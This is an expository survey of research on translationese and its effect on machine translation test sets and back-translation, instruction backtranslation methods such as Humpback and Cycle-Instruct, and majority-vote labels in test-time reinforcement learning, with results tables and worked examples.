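Translationese, the style of translated text, is simpler and more standardised than original writing. It also tends to be more explicit and to keep some traits of the source language, according to Zhang and Toral (2019) in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*. In an example from *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, a system translates "tax free" into French as "libre d'impôt", a literal version that French documents rarely use. "Pas imposable" (not taxable) is more natural.

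Most signs of translationese are less obvious. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish original German from human translations in the proceedings of the European Parliament. On passages of about 2,000 tokens, it was right 99.8% of the time. Its strongest clue was the everyday word "auch" ("also"), which is more common in original German. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) points out that a translation can have such traits and still be good.

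From 2014 to 2018, each side of the test sets at WMT, the annual machine translation contest, was half original text and half translated text, or translationese. The 2017 Chinese–English set, for example, consisted of 1,000 Chinese sentences with English translations and 1,001 English sentences with Chinese translations. The organisers could use the same set to test both directions, which halved the cost. But this meant that about half of the Chinese input to a Chinese-to-English system had itself been translated from English.

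The direct half of a test set consists of sentences that started out in the source language, and the reverse half of sentences that started out in the target language. For a German-to-English system, they compare with synthetic training data as follows:

| Sentence pairs | German input | English output or reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct half of the test set | original | human translation |
| Reverse half of the test set | human translation | original |
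| Back-translated training data | machine translation | original |
| Forward-translated training data | original | machine translation |

The reverse half has the same structure as back-translated training data, with translated input and original output, and it tends to cover the same topics. Bogoychev and Sennrich note that French newspapers report on topics such as local elections in Quebec, while the English news in WMT test sets is mostly American or international. In French-to-English translation, both the reverse half and the text used for back-translation come from English-language news.

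To separate topic from style, one experiment used English news that people had translated into French and a machine had translated back into English. The result had the topics of English news and the style of a translation. A language model trained on original English news had a perplexity of 98.0 on this text, and one trained on machine translations of French news had 99.7. If only style mattered, the second model should have had a clearly lower perplexity, so topic and style both seem to contribute to the resemblance.

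### Higher marks for translated input

Zhang and Toral examined 17 translation directions from the contests of 2016 to 2018. Using human judges' ratings from 0 to 100, they recalculated the best system's score in each direction separately for the two halves of the test set. Scores were always lower on the half with original source text, though sometimes only slightly. The best English-to-Turkish system of 2017 scored 53.4 overall, but 40.0 on original English and 65.2 on translated English. For Russian to English in 2018, the difference was only 0.1. The effect tended to be largest where the translations were worst.

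*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found the same pattern across all the systems in the 2017 and 2018 contests. On average, scores were higher on the reverse half by between 1.7 points (Russian to English) and 18.0 points (English to Latvian). BLEU scores did not follow this pattern. Of 63 English-to-German systems, 62 scored higher on the direct half, while all 50 German-to-English systems scored higher on the reverse half. In both cases, the systems scored higher on sentences originally written in English, so the content of those sentences may be the reason. Directly comparing BLEU scores between the two halves is unreliable because they contain different sentences.

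For a contest, it matters more whether the winner changes. Human judges mostly ranked the systems similarly on both halves, but BLEU was less consistent. In the worst case, Turkish to English in 2018, the correlation between systems' scores on the two halves was 0.703 for human ratings and 0.106 for BLEU.

Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings behind the 2018 claim that a Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity. Judges rated a human translation above every version of the system on the direct half of the test set, but below three versions on the reverse half. The ratings covered only 92 and 89 different sentences, too few to settle whether the system had reached parity. Graham and colleagues recommended leaving the reverse half out of future test sets.

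### Was back-translation's gain real?

These findings supported a sceptical argument about back-translation:

1. Back-translation raises BLEU only on the reverse half.
2. The reverse half resembles back-translated training data.
3. The gain is therefore an artefact of that resemblance, and will not carry over to original text, which is what people usually want translated.

The first premise had good support. At WMT 2018, Facebook's English-to-German system, trained on 226 million back-translated sentences, had the highest BLEU score of 16 systems on the reverse half of the test set but only the tenth highest on the direct half. Yet human judges ranked it first overall.

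Edunov, Ott and colleagues tested the argument in *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back Translation* (2019). In four translation directions, they compared a system trained only on real pairs with one that also used back-translation. To vary one side of a test pair at a time, they commissioned double translations from professional translators. For the direct half, the translators put the references back into the source language, which gave each original input a translated version with much the same meaning. For the reverse half, the translators put the inputs into the target language, which gave each original reference a translated alternative.

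The table shows how many BLEU points back-translation added or removed in each case.

| Input | Reference | English to German | German to English | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (direct half) | translated | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Double translation | translated | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| Translated (reverse half) | original | +7.6 | +5.7 | +10.1 | +8.5 |
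| Translated | double translation | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −5.7 |

The first and third rows confirm the first premise. Back-translation added 5.7 to 10.1 points on the reverse half and nothing overall on the direct half.

Switching to translated input raised both systems' scores by about 6 to 12 points, because translated input is easier for any system. The back-translation system's additional benefit was less than one point in every translation direction. It should have been much larger if the gain from back-translation came from familiar-looking input.

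The last two rows use the same inputs and system outputs and differ only in the reference. With a translated reference, most of the gain disappears or turns into a loss. The topics are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from whether the reference is original text.

Professional translators then rated the outputs for correctness and completeness. They saw the source sentence but did not know which system had produced each translation. They preferred the back-translation system in all four directions and on both halves. Its ratings were 0.10 to 0.31 standard deviations higher on the direct half and 0.07 to 0.11 higher on the reverse half, whereas the sceptical argument predicts a larger gain on the reverse half.

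### How a translated reference hides fluency

If the reference for "Your first 10,000 is tax free" contains the literal "libre d'impôt", a system that translates word for word gets BLEU credit for that phrase, but one that writes the more natural "pas imposable" does not. Every reference in the direct half is a translation, so writing better French may not raise a system's score there.

To check this explanation, Edunov and colleagues had each English-to-German system translate a large amount of English news, and trained a separate language model on each system's output. On translated German references, the two models had almost the same perplexity, 36.8 with back-translation and 37.2 without. On original German, the perplexities were 57.4 and 82.2. The two systems' outputs were thus about equally close to translationese, but the back-translation system's output was much closer to natural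 German. Native speakers also compared 100 pairs of German outputs without seeing the English. They found the back-translation system more fluent in 50 pairs and the other system more fluent in 33.

Both premises of the sceptical argument are therefore broadly correct, but its conclusion fails because it also assumes that BLEU measures quality equally well on both halves. The critics are still right that translated input inflates the scores of all systems and that BLEU on the reverse half exaggerates how much back-translation helps. Edunov and colleagues also tested only languages with at least five million real pairs, using large amounts of monolingual text. They worked at Facebook, which had won the contest with back-translation, so independent evidence is useful.

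### The opposite bias for forward translation

Some of that evidence comes from Bogoychev and Sennrich, who compared both kinds of synthetic data for French-to-English news translation. Four native English speakers rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. The BLEU scores below are averages over six test sets.

| Training data | BLEU, direct | BLEU, reverse | Fluency, direct | Fluency, reverse |
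|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 37.3 | 35.2 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| With back-translation | 36.0 | 39.5 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| With forward translation | 38.0 | 33.6 | 3.60 | 3.70 |

On the direct half, forward translation had the highest BLEU score and the lowest fluency. A student of forward translation learns to write machine-translated English, which has some of the same habits as the translated references. Dropping the reverse half therefore does not make BLEU neutral between the two methods, since the direct half favours forward translation. (With less data, this advantage can disappear. For Estonian to English, with 0.9 million real pairs, back-translation had the higher BLEU score on both halves.)

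The raters also judged adequacy, or how much of the meaning a translation conveys. On the direct half, the three systems scored between 4.10 and 4.18, with no significant difference. Edunov and colleagues' translators did find correctness and completeness improved on direct text. The raters in the French experiment compared meaning with a reference rather than the source sentence, and they often disagreed with one another, so their scores may have missed a small difference. On original text, the evidence that back-translation improves fluency is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

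### Treating translationese as a separate language

Riley and colleagues showed that one model can produce either natural text or translationese. Ideally, a system would learn from original English paired with original French, but one side of nearly every pair is a translation. As in tagged back-translation, they tagged each training pair whose French side a classifier labeled as original. A user can then add the tag to a new English sentence to request natural French, or omit it to request translationese.

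They tested this on the direct half of the 2014 English–French set:

| System and requested style | BLEU | Adequacy (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Tagged system, translationese | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged system, natural French | 41.5 | 4.72 |

The model scored 3.1 BLEU points lower in its natural setting than in its translationese setting. Yet raters found the natural output more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and less fluent in 24.2%, and its adequacy was at least as good. A developer who relied on BLEU would therefore choose the setting that people liked less. However, the raters agreed only weakly with one another. There was also no human evaluation for English to German, where tagging did not improve BLEU even when the requested style matched the references.

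### Test sets since 2019

The WMT organisers removed the reverse half from the news test sets in 2019. Translated input no longer inflated scores, but all the references were now translations and, as one would expect, BLEU still underrated back-translation. A system that relied heavily on back-translation came first in that year's human evaluation but eighth by BLEU. Edunov and colleagues suggest supplementing BLEU with a language model's fluency score when human judges are unavailable. The language model must not have trained on the text used for back-translation, or it will favour outputs that resemble its training data.

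As systems improved, even original text became too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors on the 2024 test set. The organisers of the next contest, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), still required every source text to be original. To find difficult documents in news, speech and social media, they also used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. Systems translated whole documents instead of isolated sentences, and professional annotators marked the errors.

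The results show why WMT (2026) still uses human judges. One system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse in the human evaluation. The human reference translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, a measure of similarity to the reference could penalise a system for being better than the reference.

### Translationese from large language models

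Large language models can produce translationese even though they learn from vast amounts of original text before they learn to translate. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked expert translators to mark unnatural passages in translations from English to Chinese and from German to English. They counted a document as having substantial translationese if the translators marked more than a fifth of it. Of the models in the study, which are now old, Mistral-7B had the highest share of such documents in English-to-Chinese translation, at 76%. Asking for a natural style in the prompt did not reliably help. When GPT-4 polished its own translations, its share fell from 43% to 25%, so it could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

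The researchers traced part of the problem to fine-tuning data. A widely used collection of translation examples consists largely of old WMT test sets, so models were being trained on the same translated references that had distorted scores. In a sample, 40% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34% of the German–English pairs had substantial translationese. The team had GPT-4 polish the references, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the polished versions. Expert translators ranked this model against one trained on the original references and one trained on GPT-4's direct translations. Its average rank for English to Chinese was 1.4, compared with 2.3 and 2.2 for the others.

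Filtering out the 20% of references that were least predictable to a pretrained model also made translations more natural and raised their scores on an automatic measure of quality. Removing too many references reduced both naturalness and measured quality. The filter works because the pretrained model learned from original text and so has information that the translated references lack.

Translationese also appears when a model writes in another language without translating. Valentini and colleagues asked two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, to continue parliamentary speeches in German. Their classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translations, compared with 100% of both models' actual translations into German. A native speaker who read a small sample of single sentences took none of Gemini's directly written German for translation, so the translationese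 may be mostly in word frequencies that readers don't notice. The cause is uncertain, but the models may have learned from translated text or may process other languages partly through English.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites evidence that models instruction-tuned on translated text have a weaker preference for idiomatic language, and that translated test sets tend to be easier and inflate scores on multilingual benchmarks. A developer who trains and tests on translations could therefore miss this weaker preference, and needs at least some test questions that native speakers wrote from scratch.

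## Instruction backtranslation for language models

In instruction backtranslation, a model writes an instruction for a response that people wrote. Back-translation likewise pairs human-written output with model-generated input. An earlier method, Self-Instruct, had the model write both the instruction and the response.

### Who writes which side

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks they wrote by hand. They repeatedly showed GPT-3, then a plain pretrained model, eight instructions and had it add new ones. Six of the eight came from the human tasks and two from the model's earlier output. They dropped any new instruction whose wording was too close to an existing one. The model then wrote inputs and answers for the remaining instructions, which produced 82,439 examples.

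One of the researchers checked 200 of these examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct in only 58%. The filters removed duplicates and texts of odd length but could not detect wrong answers. Training on the examples still helped a great deal. GPT-3 had barely followed instructions before and often did not stop when it should, so it could learn even from a wrong answer in the right format. When Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and had a better OpenAI model write new outputs, the resulting model did 10% better in human ratings.

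For classification tasks, Self-Instruct had GPT-3 choose a label first and then write an input to match, which is back-translation on a very small scale. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, most of its inputs fit the same label. For example, when asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones.

In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) used human-written text as the responses. They took 10,000 passages from the web and 5,000 from Wikipedia and asked a later version of GPT-3 what instruction each could answer. This version had already learned to follow instructions, so the method relied on a stronger model to write the instructions.

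Li and colleagues also used human-written responses, but the model they were training did all the machine's work itself. They called the result Humpback.

### How Humpback learns

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 3,200 highly rated pairs from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, as seed data. Train LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the instruction from the response.
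2. Have this reverse model write an instruction for each of 502,133 web passages.
3. Train LLaMA on the seed pairs in the usual direction, and have this model rate every new pair on a five-point scale.
4. Train LLaMA on the seed pairs and the top-rated new pairs. Have the improved model rate all the new pairs again, and train the final model on the seed pairs and the new selection.

The second round of ratings left 41,821 pairs, or about 8%. The instructions stayed the same in both rounds, so only the filter improved, whereas each round of iterative back-translation improves the synthetic inputs.

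Li and colleagues measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, here OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback's responses 83.7% of the time. Guanaco, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 71.8% of its comparisons.

### Filtering, seed data and tags

Back-translation usually helps in translation even when developers keep every pair. But Li and colleagues found that unfiltered pairs made from web passages did not improve the model at any dataset size they tried, and without the seed data, adding more of them sometimes made it worse. Adding more of the top-rated pairs, however, steadily improved the model.

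The seed data mattered just as much. When Li and colleagues trained on the filtered web pairs alone, the model did no better than one trained on human-written seed pairs. Training on both gave a large improvement. They suggest that the seed pairs show how an assistant should respond, while the web pairs add variety. Similarly, Caswell and colleagues' translation systems scored lower when trained only on back-translations than when trained only on real pairs.

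Li and colleagues also borrowed the idea of tagging. They added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to the seed examples and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to the web examples.

| Tags in training | Tags when answering | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.0 |
| One for each source | None | 62.7 |
| One for each source | Seed tag | 62.7 |
| One for each source | Both tags | 66.5 |

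More than half of the gain came from using both tags together when answering, a combination that never appeared in training. Each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so even the full difference of 6.5 points is not conclusive.

In translation, adding the back-translation tag to test sentences lowered BLEU. The difference is likely because the translation tag marks machine-written input, which users don't supply, while Humpback's web tag marks a kind of output, and users may well want the information found in web pages. The web tag therefore works more like the tag Riley and colleagues used to request natural French. Tag choice can also affect safety. On 30 sensitive prompts, the seed tag tended to produce safer responses than the others, although it did not have the highest win rate.

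### A weak filter that still helped

To find out how well the model judged its own pairs, one of the researchers labelled 250 of them by hand as high or low quality. A fifth were high quality, which makes 50 good pairs and 200 bad ones. The first-round model had a precision of 0.44 and a recall (the share of good pairs that it kept) of 0.09, the second-round model 0.52 and 0.44, and GPT-4, tested for comparison, 0.88 and 0.92. In approximate numbers of pairs, this means:

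| Filter | Kept | Good | Bad | Win rate after training on 100 kept pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 50 | 200 | not reported |
| First round | 10 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | 35.7 |
| Second round | 42 | 22 | 20 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 46 | 6 | 41.0 |

The second-round filter missed more than half of the good pairs, and nearly half of what it kept was bad. If its precision was the same on the whole collection, about 20,000 of the 41,821 pairs in the final training set were bad. (It may not have been, since the filter kept 17% of the labelled pairs but only 8% of the collection.)

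Such a filter can still help, partly because missing good pairs does little harm when there are half a million to choose from. The proportion of good pairs among those kept matters more. In the second round the filter kept 44% of the good pairs and 10% of the bad ones, so the odds that a pair was good rose from one to four to slightly better than even. Filtering with GPT-4 instead raised them to nearly eight to one.

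The bad pairs that remain may also do limited harm. Some "low quality" pairs are mediocre rather than useless, their responses are still human writing, and the seed pairs show the model what a good response looks like. This would explain why GPT-4's much cleaner selection raised the win rate by only 3.3 points over the second round. However, the standard errors are again about three points, so the win rates in the table don't reliably separate the three filters. The failure of the unfiltered data is better evidence for filtering.

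The filter's recall rose from 0.09 to 0.44 in the second round, even though it learned partly from pairs that the first round had wrongly approved, which could have made it worse. The small rise in precision means little, since the first round kept only ten pairs and one more or less changes precision by several points. Confirmation bias is more limited here than in ordinary self-training because the model's mistakes affect which passages it learns from, but it cannot reword them to fit its own habits.

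### Is a web passage an answer?

Any sentence in the target language is a good translation of something. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026), for instance, translated into Spanish 192 sentences by elders of a Nawatl-speaking community in Mexico, and could use all 192 as outputs. A web passage, however, may not be a good answer to anything, which Li and colleagues acknowledge by listing two assumptions: that some web text would make an ideal response to some instruction, and that a model can work out what the instruction was.

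One passage in *LongForm* praises pizza rolls, recommends mixing them into macaroni cheese, and jokes that the writer will probably die before 30 of a heart attack or mouth burns. GPT-3 generated the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food" for it. The instruction fits the passage, but a model trained on the pair will learn to claim that it has a favourite snack and expects to die young.

Sometimes the reverse model has to write a rather strange request. One of Li and colleagues' passages advertises a sports-coaching business, describing its eight- and twelve-session programmes and the reports parents receive. The model wrote an instruction in which the business's owner asks what to include in materials for parents. The passage could be part of those materials, but it does not give advice on what to include.

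This difference probably explains why filtering matters so much more here than in back-translation. A clumsy synthetic input doesn't change the human-written output of a translation pair, but web text may be unsuitable as an output however good the reverse model is.

### What the model learned

Li and colleagues illustrate Humpback's progress in mathematical reasoning with a question about Jeff, who jogs a three-mile course twice, first in 20 minutes and then in 25. His average speed is 6 miles in 45 minutes, or 8 miles per hour. The model trained only on seed data counted just one lap and answered 4. Humpback correctly divided 6 miles by 45 minutes, but gave the result as 13.33 miles per hour.

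The method had improved, but the answer was less accurate. Judging by the digits, the model seems to have calculated 0.1333 miles per minute and then moved the decimal point instead of multiplying by 60. The model itself, or a judge such as GPT-4, could easily miss this when rating a response on how helpful and well organised it looks.

Tests of knowledge gave mixed results. On MMLU, the 65-billion-parameter Humpback scored 59.0% when given only the question, compared with 54.8% for the original LLaMA. But LLaMA scored 63.4% when the prompt included five worked examples, so it already had knowledge that it didn't use when given only the question. Humpback therefore seems to have learned mainly how to respond to a question, even though its training passages contained many facts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 78.9%. The 33-billion-parameter model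 had a larger drop on PIQA and also fell from 58.6% to 46.4% on a set of elementary science questions.

### Rewriting the answers

A model could improve web passages that are poor answers. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) generated instructions for passages from Dolma, an open web collection, and rated the pairs much as Humpback's developers had. They then gave each pair to Llama 2 Chat, Meta's finished assistant, and prompted it to rewrite the passage as a direct answer, copying text where possible and trying not to add facts.

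The next table compares versions of Llama 2 70B trained on the results. The first win rate is measured against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last two are measured against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for the judges' preference for long responses.

| Training data | Pairs | Win rate (%) | Corrected, GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | Corrected, Claude 3 Opus as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
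| Humpback's filtered pairs | 41,800 | 88.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Dolma, filtered | 51,200 | 87.4 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Dolma, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.5 | 17.4 | 21.5 |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7 | 16.7 | 19.1 |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Dolma, filtered, answers written from scratch | 25,600 | 87.6 | 17.8 | 17.5 |

By the first measure, rewriting helped more than filtering, and doing both was best. The last row shows a model trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers to the same instructions, written without seeing the passages. It did worse than the model trained on rewritten passages, which suggests that the web text contributed something Llama 2 Chat would not have written on its own.

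The corrected scores weaken these conclusions. The advantage of rewriting passages over writing answers from scratch shrinks to about 0.1 points. Adding rewriting to filtering makes no difference when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, though it still gains 1.4 points with Claude. Of the three larger Dolma sets, both judges scored the one with rewriting and no filtering highest. Nguyen and colleagues put less weight on these figures because the scores are close together, but the results suggest that filtering matters less once a model has rewritten the answers.

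Two examples show that rewriting a web passage can make a response more accurate but can also add unsupported details. One instruction asked when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe. The web passage, a cluttered page from the orchestra's archive, contained the correct date, November 1990, and the rewritten response included it. Without the passage, Llama 2 Chat put the tour in 1971 and described a recording from it that supposedly won a Grammy. Another passage was a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewritten press release added enthusiastic quotations from the heads of both companies that were not in the passage.

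Rewriting gives up part of the protection that back-translation offers, because the student now learns to produce machine-written text. It also relies on more human work than the 3,200 seed pairs suggest, since Llama 2 Chat had learned from 1.4 million annotated examples by Li and colleagues' count. The results were worse when Nguyen and colleagues used a model trained only on the seed pairs to do the rewriting, and a smaller chat model also did worse. At least some of the gain therefore came from a better-trained teacher.

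### From answer to instruction and back

Researchers have also tried to remove the seed pairs altogether. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, treated questions and answers as two languages and adapted iterative back-translation to them. A paragraph with a question mark counts as a question and any other paragraph as an answer. The base model tidies each into a clear question or a coherent answer. Two copies of the model then take turns:

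1. The first writes answers to the real questions.
2. The second learns to recover the real questions from those answers.
3. The second writes questions for the real answers.
4. The first learns to recover the real answers from those questions.

Each copy learns to produce text from the collection. But the final training set combines both kinds of pair, so some of its target answers are still machine-written. An optional filter gives the synthetic side of each pair to the opposite model, which tries to reconstruct the original side, and discards the 5% of pairs with the worst reconstructions.

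The table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 47.1 before training.

| Source of the text | Best back-translation with seed pairs | Cycle-Instruct with filter | Training on complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly | 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Open Assistant | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

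Cycle-Instruct beat seed-based back-translation on all four sources and came close to training on complete pairs. But the seed-based method had no self-rating step like Humpback's, so the comparison does not show that seed data is unnecessary. For raw text such as WikiHow, GPT-4o mini wrote the missing halves of the "complete" pairs, so the last column is a less demanding comparison than it looks.

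The sources also suited the method. Shen and colleagues made the first two sets of unpaired text by removing one side of existing instruction pairs, so nearly every text in the answer set was a real answer, and WikiHow consists of how-to articles. Ordinary web text would be a much harder test. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the question-mark rule can fail on stories and other texts without explicit questions.

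Additional rounds improved scores little overall. Scores on Dolly, which contains many kinds of task, rose steadily over three rounds, while those on Open Assistant and WikiHow stayed nearly flat. Filtering raised scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points on three sources but made almost no difference on Dolly.

Recovering the original is weaker evidence here than in translation, because many questions share the same answer. A model could not recover Jeff's question from "8 miles per hour". Humpback's wrong answer repeats the distances and times in its working, so the question would be easy to recover. A round-trip filter might therefore keep the wrong answer and discard the right one.

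*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further in chemistry by using the likelihood of recovering the input as the reward. One language model works in both directions, so the risk of a private code is the same as in translation.

### Two pipelines from 2026

Developers have since moved the method into pretraining. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns whole pretraining collections into pairs of instructions and answers, about three per document, by matching each document with general instruction templates and filling them in from the document. Each question must make sense without its document. "What club does Helen like?" fails because nobody can answer it without the story about Helen. The total length of the pairs stays within that of the source document, which allows a fair comparison with training on the original text. The paper trains models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch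 on the two resulting datasets, which contain about 23 billion and 300 billion tokens.

*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied instruction backtranslation to the humanities and social sciences, where few questions have answers that a program can check. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B selected and cleaned web documents and wrote a detailed instruction for each. It then answered each instruction without seeing the document, and the pipeline kept only the pairs for which this answer agreed with the document's main content. Finally, the model wrote a new answer using both the instruction and the document, so the human text served as a source of facts and style rather than as the answer itself.

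Peng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on about 230,000 of these pairs and tested it on 16 benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.7 |
| Plain reverse instructions, as in *LongForm* | 37.6 |
| More detailed instructions | 51.3 |
| The same, with the round-trip check | 55.2 |
| The same, with answers written from the documents | 57.8 |

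The plain method made this model much worse, even though Peng and colleagues had already selected and cleaned the documents. It slightly improved an older base model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 34.4 to 37.0. The newer model likely got worse because it learned to imitate web documents, most of which provide worse answers than it could already write.

The round-trip check has its own weakness, because the instructions have to summarise the document's main points and describe its structure. This makes the document much easier to reproduce, but few users write requests that already outline the answer.

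Most of the final improvement was in the model's writing. Its score on writing tests rose from 32.0 to 60.0, while its MMLU score fell from 77.1 to 76.8.

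## Majority votes as training labels for language models

Instruction backtranslation needs human-written text that could serve as an answer. A developer who has only questions, such as a list of mathematics problems, must have the model write the answers and then choose which to train on. Majority voting is one simple way to choose.

### With and without an answer key

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, describes an earlier method for questions with known answers. As *EpiCaR* (2026) summarises it, each round has four steps:

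1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the known correct answer.
3. For questions the model got wrong, supply the correct answer as a hint and have it write reasoning that leads there.
4. Fine-tune the model on both sets of reasoning, and repeat.

The answer key keeps wrong final answers out of the training set, but not bad reasoning. On a yes-or-no question, careless reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. *STaR* reports many poor explanations in such settings and leaves open how to filter them. The starting model also has to do better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving this way even on arithmetic.

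*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) showed that taking the majority vote among sampled answers improves accuracy on reasoning tasks, and suggested using such votes to make training data. A few months later, Huang, Gu and colleagues did this without an answer key in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), using a model with 540 billion parameters. According to *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023), they sampled several solutions to each question at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more likely), kept those that ended in the majority answer, and added reformatted copies, such as the answer without its reasoning.

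Fine-tuning on the majority's solutions raised accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and by 4.4 to 4.8 points on three other reasoning tests. The improvement depends on the vote, because training only on the majority's solutions makes the majority answer more likely. Training on all of the model's samples would on average leave it unchanged, as in forward translation.

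### Agreement as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. Their procedure for each question is:

1. Sample 64 solutions from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the label.
3. Pick 32 of the solutions, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. Update the model so that rewarded solutions become more likely, and let the updated model vote next time.

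This method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers, before it is evaluated. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

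| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, the first model improved almost as much as it did when trained on the same questions with the correct answers. It also improved on tests whose questions it had not trained on. The trained models also beat the starting model's majority vote. On AMC, the average accuracy of a smaller model's single answers ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes, so training did more than teach it to give its usual majority answer every time.

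Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so difficulty can't explain many of its failures. Training on the easiest problems raised its accuracy on them to 71.2% and cut the average response from about 2,300 tokens to 600. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It applied the same method to the instruction-tuned version of the model, whose MATH-500 score rose only from 73.2% to 77.9%. The untuned version had reached 73.0% after Zuo and colleagues' training, about where the instruction-tuned version started.

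On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's first votes gave the correct label for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose three of ten solutions to the question about minutes in a week give the answer 1,440, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The majority label, 1,440, is wrong, but the other seven solutions still correctly get a reward of 0.

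This is less reassuring than it sounds. The usual training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of solutions, and Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, show that if a share *f* of the group matches the label, each matching solution gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

This is 0.33 when nine of ten solutions agree and 1.53 when only three do. In the example, training makes only the three solutions that end in 1,440 more likely, and the effect is strong. With the correct label, all ten rewards would be 0 and the question would have no effect on training. So the model learns a wrong answer even though 70% of the rewards are correct.

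### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

Wang and colleagues split the error of a majority vote into two parts. The population majority is the answer a model would give most often if it were sampled on the same question without limit. A label can be wrong because the population majority is wrong, or because a limited sample happens to have a different majority.

To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that only two answers are possible and that the number of samples *m* is odd, which rules out ties. Let *B* be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the probability that the sample's majority differs from the population's. The probability *U* that the label is wrong is then

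$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V$$

If the population majority is right, *U* equals *V*, and chance variation is the only danger. If it is wrong, *U* equals 1 − *V*, and chance variation is the only hope. When the model is right with probability ρ, chance variation satisfies

$$V\le e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}$$

so it shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows. (The bound is loose. For 33 samples and ρ = 0.6 it allows 52%, while the exact value is 12%.) The table gives the exact probability, in per cent, that the majority label is wrong.

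| Samples | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 31.7 | 68.3 |
| 33 | 12.1 | 87.9 |
| 101 | 2.1 | 97.9 |

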